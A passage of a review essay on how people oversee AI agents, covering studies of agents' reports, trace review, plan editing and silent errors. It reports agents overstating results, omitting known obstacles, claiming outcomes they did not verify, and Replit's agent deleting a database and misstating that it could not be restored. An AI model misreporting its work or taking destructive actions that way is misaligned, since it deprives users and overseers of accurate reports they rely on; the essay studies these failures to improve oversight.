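OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces these omissions. Some of the problem is therefore in how the model reports by default, which a developer can change by telling it what a report should contain.

Overstatement is harder to fix in this way, and harder to catch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. A list of tool calls would not expose this, since the models did run experiments. To catch it, someone has to look at the numbers and know what a good result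 would have been.

Most inaccurate reports from agents probably do little lasting harm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, which covered several kinds of friction between developers and agents, including inaccurate progress reports. Most episodes of friction took developers effort to deal with and reduced their trust, but did no damage. However, in most of the visibly resolved cases, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly, and a developer who believes an inaccurate report has no reason to do so.

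### What readers do with stated reasons

People might make up for unreliable accounts by reading them critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each saw a picture and a short text about a moral situation, followed by a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a step or inserted a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgments.

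| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest to notice. Since 15.5% of people reported an error even in sound reasoning, taking out a step raised the figure by only 24 percentage points. The participants had also just read a question asking whether there was an error, which nobody puts to a traveller glancing at a booking. (Some may have noticed the gap and thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.)

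Trust correlated with agreement at 0.82 and with reporting an error at −0.45. People who noticed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Park and colleagues conclude that users often equate trust with agreement, whatever the flaws in the reasoning, but their figures support a milder conclusion, since flaws did lower trust when people noticed them.

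The researchers acknowledge that the direction of cause is also unclear. Someone who likes a verdict may read the reasoning less carefully, but someone who finds an error in the reasoning may also turn against the verdict. Agreement is a defensible basis for trust on a moral question with no answer key, because the reader has little else to go on, whereas a traveller can check an agent's claims about fares by looking them up.

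Confident wording also made participants less likely to report an error. When the reasoning used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

Park and colleagues also gave the task to six AI models, which is relevant to the proposal to have a second model check the first. The models, too, had most difficulty with missing steps, catching between 30% and 68% of them, depending on the model. A separate test showed that instructions made a large difference. The detection rate for missing steps was 31% with a generic question and 79% with a prompt describing the kinds of error, each with false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the rate to 90%,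 but with false alarms on half of the sound explanations. With good instructions, an automated reader can therefore do better than the average participant did, although the participants had no description of the errors to look for. The difficulty with missing steps matters because they are also the most common flaw in unedited model reasoning, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations that Park and colleagues sampled.

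### Layouts that people like and layouts that help

Lim and colleagues recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and had them compare six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, logic and factual questions. In one task, some of the reasoning contained one planted mistake, and participants had to find the step where it occurred.

| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the planted error |
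|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular layout, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Many agents show their users something similar. An orderly plan may produce the same illusion of explanatory depth that He and colleagues suspected in their loan experiment, though Lim and colleagues did not test for it.

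The samples are small. A preference of 26% over 22% is 13 people against 11. Each person judged each layout only once in the error task, so the false-alarm rates rest on a few dozen judgments at most. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 judgments, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is less likely to be chance. Two of the layouts, the series of smaller problems and the template, also had planted errors in the factual questions, and the others did not, so their scores are not quite comparable with the rest.

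Plain text may have done better because a reader can follow it from top to bottom and stop where it goes wrong. With a plan and a separate solution, the reader has to compare the two. This would fit the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made checking less work.

### When stated reasoning is informative

An incomplete account can still be useful. In the layout experiment, people found nearly every error planted in the plain text, whether or not that text described how GPT-5 computed its answer.

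Written reasoning can also show part of how a model reached its answer, at least on hard problems. A model that cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results has to put some of its actual working into the text, as a person doing long division on paper leaves the remainders on the page. When the model can solve a problem without writing anything, the text may still be accurate, but it need not contain any of the working.

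The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without written reasoning. According to the newsletter Transformer, it outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this by an order of magnitude. Such a model can surely choose among three flights without written reasoning, so it could write its stated reason for the choice entirely afterwards. An agent that spends a day moving a company's records to a new system will probably have to keep notes, and those notes are better evidence of what it was doing than an explanation written later.

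A user also learns more from a problem the agent reports than from a report that mentions none. A traveller can act on the news that one airline's site failed to load, but she doesn't learn much if the agent mentions no problem, because the models in OpenAI's tests often didn't mention known obstacles.

### What the answer can settle and what needs a record

The traveller can use her agent's account of its steps to decide what to check in the log, provided the model did not write the log. If the agent says it compared four airlines, she can look for all four and will find only three. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that Alan Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 for such outside records of agents' behaviour, including activity logs and real-time monitoring.

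A claim about an outcome needs evidence of the outcome itself, not just evidence that the agent did something relevant. "Your flight is booked" needs the airline's confirmation, and "all tests pass" needs the output of the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface should mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. This would have caught the agent that only searched its test files, but it wouldn't catch an agent that ran the wrong tests. Statements about what can still be done also need to be verified. In 2025, Replit's coding agent wrongly told a user that he could not restore a database it had deleted.

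Users should believe an agent's stated reason only as far as they can check the facts in it. The traveller can check the fares and accept the booking on that basis, but she should not infer that the agent will choose by price next time. Asking it again won't help, because the second explanation comes from the same source as the first. To find out whether price determines the agent's choice, someone has to change the prices or the order of the results and see what it does. Few travellers will do that for a weekend trip, so in practice developers and outside testers do it, since they can run the same booking hundreds of times.

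For now, users still have to check the steps themselves, which takes time. The typical coding session logged 59 actions, and the developer had turned to the four-claim report to avoid reading them.

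## Checking the record of what an agent did: the Magentic-UI studies

A user who doubts an agent's account of its work can read the trace instead. Microsoft built Magentic-UI, a research tool, partly to study how people oversee an agent and how to make that easier. Microsoft Research's announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* (2025), describes a tool that browses the web, writes and runs code, and reads files.

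### An agent built for supervision

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who needs a shuttle to work the next day. She types her request, and a lead model called the orchestrator writes a plan in plain English. She corrects the booking link, adds the pick-up spot and accepts the plan. The orchestrator then passes each step to a specialised agent, such as one that controls a web browser. She can watch the browser live and take it over by clicking in it, for example to pick another seat. The agent pauses for her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. Afterwards she can go through its actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

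The approval prompts come from a component called the action guard. The developers sorted the agent's possible actions into three groups by whether they are irreversible. The agent goes ahead with actions that never are, such as scrolling a page, and asks first for those that always are, such as uploading a file. Clicking a button falls in the third group because it may only open a menu or it may place an order, so a language model determines whether each click needs the user's approval.

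The trace fills one side of the screen. It lists the agent's actions and its reasons for them under each step of the plan, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When a step is finished, its actions collapse under a short summary.

Mozannar and colleagues expect people to run several tasks at once, limited mainly by their ability to oversee all the agents. A later description, Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, presents a version that runs on smaller models on consumer hardware and still lets users approve actions and take over from the agent.

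### The aquarium question

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (February 2026) reported three studies of how well people check this trace. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The participants had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers in a file, and work out how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who planned four visits in a year.

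Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. Most often (six times), the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The recipe task went wrong in five of ten attempts, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizers. The pizza task failed only once in nine attempts. In that case, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two.

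When the agent estimates the youth price, it makes a silent error, a mistake that leaves the result looking correct. The agent still gives a saving in dollars, and nothing about the number shows that it is based on a guess. Some participants saw warning signs but carried on. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after remarking that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website.

Other problems were harder to call errors. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so a real family might have found more of the answers wrong. People also changed their minds about what they wanted. One got five of the six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough."

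A sample this small can reveal a problem that occurs most of the time. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, 10 failures in 12 attempts would put the true failure rate on this task between about 52% and 98%. But that rate reflects both the person and the agent, since even the people who noticed the estimate couldn't get a correct answer from the agent. The researchers also chose the task because it sometimes caused errors. The result therefore shows that people can still end up with wrong answers when they have a detailed trace, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

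### Why a sensible process is reassuring

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. They showed the summaries to 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part before, and asked them whether an agent's finished answer was correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It then listed the assumptions the agent had made. When pricing museum memberships, for example, the agent assumed that the user didn't want to bring guests.

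| Summary | Right judgments on wrong answers | Right judgments on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The results for the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgments on the wrong answers. Each summary was also tested on its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. People's written comments about their mistakes are better evidence. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

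The steps were usually logical. A flowchart for the aquarium question would show that the agent looked up the daily prices, looked up the price of the passes, multiplied by four visits and subtracted. That method is right, but the flowchart would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up.

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong: two because its method was bad, and 18 because it made a mistake while carrying out a good method. If a user rejects every answer with a bad method, 18 of the remaining 98 are still wrong. Her risk of accepting a wrong answer has fallen only from 20% to about 18%, but she may think it is much lower because she has seen a sensible method behind every answer she accepted.

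The flowchart misled people, and participants ranked it below the other two summaries, both for preference and for how well they thought it helped them check. The plan-then-solution layout in Lim and colleagues' study also misled people, but it was popular.

The specification has an advantage over a trace because many errors are things the agent didn't do or find. A trace lists what the agent did, while a list of requirements has an entry for the youth price even when the price is missing. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two formats gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any."

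People still needed to see the process for context. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They rated the full trace best for checking, although they liked it least.

### Faster checks, but no more errors found

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement now took the user to the highlighted text and screenshots behind it, and each requirement was marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web.

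The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) within the groups. People who found an error took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface, a difference of 41 seconds. The standard deviation within each group was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.66, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. The researchers report it as −0.65 because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

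| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds taken when an error was found | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Right judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals show that 12 participants are too few to establish much. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any. The interval for accuracy is consistent with a moderate loss as well as a large gain. Only the interval for participants' confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every judgment as independent when several came from the same person. The rise in confidence is concerning enough to justify a larger study.

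The accuracy figures amount to 35 right judgments out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The reported averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. They did better with the new interface only because they rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

Checking at this level barely pays. Ana, who checked none of her 100 bookings, lost 20 hours to errors. On the same assumptions, a person who checked as quickly and accurately as these participants would lose about 21 hours with the ordinary trace and 19 with the new interface. (Those two hours come almost entirely from the two correct answers that people rejected, so they could easily be chance.)

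The false confidence may come partly from the green ticks. The researchers made the annotations by hand and based them on the agent's claims, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick. The study therefore tested a tidier display of what the agent reported. Ticks based on an independent check might have helped more, but the researchers didn't test them in these studies.

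Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Silent errors in programming

People might have missed these errors only because the traces were awkward to read. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a setting where that matters less, because participants could inspect and run the agent's work directly. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent error that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functionality.

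Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed what participants did and recorded how far each attempt got. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable data (39%). In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

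| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two errors without such a targeted check.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but in 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the error. In another five, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it. A better display could help with those five, but it would do little for someone who never thinks of testing a refund. A list of requirements that showed which ones nobody had tested might help that person. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest such a list but did not try it.

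The results on confidence agree with those of the trace studies. After missing a silent error, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness higher, on average, on the one they caught.

The researchers also looked for outward signs of good checking, using glasses that tracked participants' gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. At first, people who fixed errors seemed to move their eyes less often, but most of the differences in eye movement disappeared, and one reversed, when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The watch readings did not separate successes from failures either. People did spend longer on the tasks where they caught the error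 (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, which a product that measured oversight by counting clicks would not record.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent errors that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Lee and See's concern that people check less when a system seems to be working.

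After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were right. They then fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the gain. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get this feedback, because nobody tells them about errors they missed.

The tasks were artificial in other ways. Two thirds of them contained an error, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The errors also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% depends on which errors the researchers planted.

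### Reviewing the work after the agent has finished

People do not usually study a whole trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking and rules of thumb instead of full review. Several newer designs are therefore meant to make a short review more useful.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first measured how much of a trace a reviewer needs. In 96 web tasks, agents took 12.3 steps on average, but only 3.1 of them helped to show where the answer came from. HANSEL uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter and opens them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong city, the user can change the city on that page and see the right results.

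In a study with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort tasks took. The comparison covers only correctly completed tasks, so it does not show that people caught more errors. HANSEL also missed about 14% of the pages that human reviewers considered evidence, and an error on one of those pages would be easy to overlook.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Trace2Flow, which turns a finished trace into a diagram of connected steps. The user can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, change it and run it again. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed tasks that had gone wrong. They judged the result correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%) when they had only the chat, the list of completed steps and the output, and in 15 of 23 (65%) when they also had the diagram.

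This looks like the opposite of the flowchart result. The individual errors suggest why.

| Error | Noticed with chat only | Noticed with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out one of three output sheets | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent did not filter out reviews it had already stored | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
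| The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the process was wrong. For example, a missing output sheet shows up as a missing branch. The diagram helped least when the process was sound but the agent misjudged a fact, as with the fictional place, which is the same kind of mistake as the invented youth price. People did best when they compared several sources, such as the prompt, the diagram and the output. Those who compared the diagram with other sources were right in 11 of 13 sessions, while the two who looked only at the diagram were both wrong.

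Every task in the study contained an error, however, so a tool that only made people more suspicious would also have scored well. Wu and colleagues' interviews are evidence against that explanation, because many of the people who found the structural errors pointed to the part of the diagram that showed the error. A test that included correct results would settle whether suspicion explains the scores.

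### Returning to the step that went wrong

Participants in the aquarium study wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. VibeTrace, a tool for coding agents described by Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) in *From Watching to Steering*, allows this. It draws the agent's actions as a chain, with failures in red. The user can start a new branch at any earlier action, give a new instruction and keep the work done up to that point. The old branch stays visible for comparison.

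The evidence for the diagram is stronger than the evidence for branching. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had failed. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with an ordinary log. However, they could tell from the questions what to look for, whereas most people in the programming study misjudged what to look for.

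Yan and colleagues tested branching itself only with eight expert users and no comparison group. One asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent built all of it in colours and a style he didn't want. He went back to just before the agent started building, which preserved an earlier discussion of the features, and told it to agree the design with him first. The second version suited him better. Branching saved him from starting over, but he still threw away the first version, and he could have given the same instruction before the agent built anything.

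## Editing an agent's plan before it acts: an experiment with everyday tasks

Changing a line in a plan takes less work than cancelling a flight or rebuilding an application, so many agents show their plan and let the user edit it before they act. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether editing the plan leads to better results and to trust that better matches what the agent can do. (He and Gadiraju also ran the loan experiment.) The study analysed the results of 248 online participants, who each did six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed, and worked in a simulation, so no real money changed hands.

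### Who edited and who supervised

The agent first wrote a plan with numbered steps. Its software then turned each main step into exactly one action, such as a search or a payment. Participants learned this rule in a tutorial.

About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan before the agent started, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. About half of each group supervised the execution. They saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, ask for a different one or specify one themselves. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

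Three of the six plans had a flaw. The currency plan put two trades under one main step, so the agent would make only one of them. The credit-card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, though the user had given only the last five digits. The plan for booking a TV repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's tools.

The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

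| Task | Plan | No involvement | Supervised only | Edited only | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
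| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Scoring one person's trust

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted that it would lead to a correct outcome. The researchers separately rated each plan's quality from 1 to 5. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the participant's calibrated trust in planning.

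Suppose Mara, who can't edit the plans, trusts all of them except those for the TV repair and the trip.

| Task | Plan's rating | Does Mara trust it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| Credit-card payment | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| TV repair | 3 | No | 1 |
| Alarm | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| Flights | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | No | 0 |

Her calibrated trust is 3/6, or 0.50. Someone who trusted all six plans without reading them would get the same score, because three of the six were correct.

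The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Judging by the scores for each task, people who could not edit trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had no resolution. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible, since each was neatly structured and covered most of what the task required.

Some sensible answers lose points under this measure, though. Mara loses a point for distrusting the trip plan, although the agent got the trip right only 6% of the time when it worked alone. She loses another for trusting the credit-card plan, which worked 78% of the time despite its flaw. Someone who correctly predicted the agent's most likely result on every task would have scored only 4/6. The score therefore reflects agreement with the researchers about the plan as written, as well as the ability to predict the result.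 Even so, about 84% of the people who couldn't edit trusted the currency plan, which never gave them the right result.

People judged the execution more accurately than they had judged the plan. The researchers scored trust in the execution the same way, but compared it with whether the result was correct. The group with no involvement scored 0.66 on average, compared with the 0.54 they would have scored by trusting every result. Only 11% of that group had distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted its execution, perhaps because a missing trade is easier to notice once the agent has stopped after the first one.

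### How editing made good plans worse

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

These groups received 726 plans, of which 363 were correct. The paper's counts imply that only 336 were correct after editing. Some of those 336 must be currency plans that participants had repaired, since about 14 participants got the agent to make both trades. If those were the only full repairs, participants repaired 14 flawed plans and damaged 41 correct ones. On the alarm task, where the plan needed no changes, letting participants edit the plan also significantly reduced the share of correct results.

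Whether editing pays depends on how many plans are flawed to begin with. Suppose that a share *f* of plans is flawed, and that users repair a share *r* of the flawed plans and damage a share *d* of the correct ones. Editing increases the number of correct plans only if

*f* × *r* > (1 − *f*) × *d*

By these estimates, editing repaired about 4% of the flawed plans (*r*) and damaged about 11% of the correct ones (*d*), so it would have repaired as many plans as it damaged only if about three quarters of them had been flawed. A more skilled editor, who repairs half of the flawed plans and damages 2% of the correct ones, repairs more plans than they damage once more than about 4% are flawed. As agents write better plans, fewer people will edit well enough to improve them overall.

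Editing the plan also significantly raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising execution raised effort. The researchers had planned for half an hour but paid people who did both for an extra ten minutes. One participant wrote that planning was hard and "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who edited were less confident in the plan, and people who supervised were less confident in the execution, but neither group's trust was better calibrated.

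### Why supervision helped with the trip

Supervising the execution clearly helped on only one task, the trip to Japan, where it raised the share of correct results from about 5% to 23%. The request listed seven sights, set a date for visiting the deer park in Nara and capped the hotel price.

The plan was to generate some itineraries, ask the user to choose one and then book matching hotels. When the agent ran alone, it usually chose route 1 itself, but route 2 was the one that fitted the request, so the hotels were wrong as well.

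Nobody could have prevented this by editing the plan. The routes did not exist yet, and the plan already contained the right step. But a supervisor saw the agent propose route 1 after the routes had come back, could compare them with the request, and could pick route 2 instead. (Most didn't. More than three quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong.)

In the currency task, supervisors could see that the agent had made only one trade, but they could not add another through the interface. None of those who had to accept the original plan got a correct result. So supervision helped when the error became visible during the work and the supervisor could correct it.

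### What belongs to the people and what to the model

Many of the errors were specific to GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where its plan was rated 5, and in almost half of those 235 it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Current models are much more reliable. In *Waypoint* (November 2026), Felder, Cena and Chen had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol add features to a real bookmark manager 48 times, and every version passed the tests of the requirements in the task description.

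The findings about people are likely to last longer. Participants trusted a plausible plan whether or not it was right, damaged good plans while trying to improve them, and found the work tiring. But the experiment gave them little chance to do better. All three flaws concerned the agent's software, such as its rule of one action per step, and anyone who read the currency plan for its meaning would have found both trades in it. The tasks were also not the participants' own. They knew nothing about the trip to Japan beyond the request, which the agent also had.

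### When the user knows something the agent does not

By contrast, a traveller planning her own weekend in Lisbon may know that her sister lands on Friday night, which no agent can work out from a request for a weekend under €600. Researchers have tested several systems on tasks like this.

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a shared workspace where a person and an agent can both act and message each other at any time. They chose tasks in which users have unstated preferences or expertise. In the main test, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent across 150 sessions and compared the results with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

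| Task | Joint result preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 76% to 96% |
| Analysing a data table | 74% | 62% to 86% |
| Writing up related research | 66% | 53% to 79% |

Trip planning, where preferences matter most, showed the largest gain. People may favour work that they helped to shape. Part of the gain also comes from the comparison itself, since the autonomous agent did not receive the information that users gave the other agent along the way. But an agent that gives users no way to add such information has the same disadvantage in real use.

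Collaboration also had drawbacks when a language model played the user and each team had a limited number of steps. Working alone, the GPT-4o agent finished 87% of its travel plans, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. With the simulated user, it finished only 74%, but their average quality was 0.67. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average was 0.52 alone and 0.49 together. Real people made sure that every task was finished, but Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of those sessions, such as the agent working without telling the user what it was doing.

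*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a planning tool for researchers that shows the agent's plan as a list inside the user's project document. The user can assign each step to the agent or keep it, correct a step's output (such as by adding a paper the agent missed) and then change the remaining steps. Sixteen researchers compared Cocoa with a chat interface to the same agent. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, but their ratings of ease of use and of how useful the output was did not differ significantly. The lab study is therefore evidence that people feel more in control with Cocoa, but not that they get better results.

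Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the lab. One had the agent look up the main literature, added material from their own interviews, and then asked the agent to propose interventions based on both. Another kept the step about a project's main innovation, saying "I don't trust the agent" with it because nobody had done it before.

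The *Waypoint* study helps separate what users correct from what they add. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint. Waypoint lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each and lets the user comment on any part of the plan. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans and also built the features 16 times without a plan. The versions built with and without a plan all passed the tests.

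Reviewing the plans achieved nothing by that standard, but the tests covered only what the task description required, and the developers had asked for more. One wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the remaining days shown. Felder and colleagues traced 51 such requests, including some for extra tests or a particular technical approach. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 requests from the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 from the ordinary ones. Even a perfect agent would have had to guess at many of these wishes if nobody had asked the developers.

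Felder and colleagues had also interviewed ten practitioners before building the tool. One described a plan that depended on a connection between two systems. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but it was recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who knows of such a constraint can save an agent hours of wasted work.

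Better plan review did not measurably improve developers' understanding. With Waypoint, they were more ready to let the agent proceed (3.88 versus 3.38 out of 5), but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. They also spent 18 minutes on review and revision instead of 8.

### When the error shows

A user who has no special knowledge to add can still help by catching errors, provided the errors are visible when the user looks.

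*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets users step in on individual actions instead of editing a plan. Its browser agent displays each action for up to five seconds before taking it, and the user can stop it, do a few steps by hand and then let it resume. On 27 web tasks, the agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 48% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a person, who took 15% of the steps. People mostly stepped in when the agent repeated an action that didn't work or did something obviously wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

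These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The users were three of the authors, who knew the system well, and people working without the agent already succeeded 89% of the time. On 27 tasks, the gain from 89% to 95% amounts to fewer than two tasks. With a much weaker model, users and the agent together succeeded only 81% of the time, which is worse than people working alone. The clearer benefit is that the agent saved users work. People working alone needed about ten steps per task, while those working with the GPT-4o agent needed about one.

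*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) also supports involving users while the agent works. People who could inspect, question and redirect a spreadsheet agent at each step checked its work better and came to think differently about the task.

Some errors are in the plan from the start but are hard to see because they lie in the agent's assumptions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried to draw attention to such errors. They gave 214 people AI plans for writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Some plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps, and the drafts had the same faults. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to pick a step and name an assumption the AI must have made. Others had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed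 or changed, and another group did both.

Naming an assumption reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental load. Doing both exercises was no better, and perhaps worse. In separate interviews, people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a company that asked its users to choose between these designs would probably end up with the wrong one.

This approach might have caught the gap in the credit-card plan, where the agent assumed that five digits were enough to identify a card. It could not have helped with the trip to Japan, because that plan was sound.

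### How experienced developers divide the work

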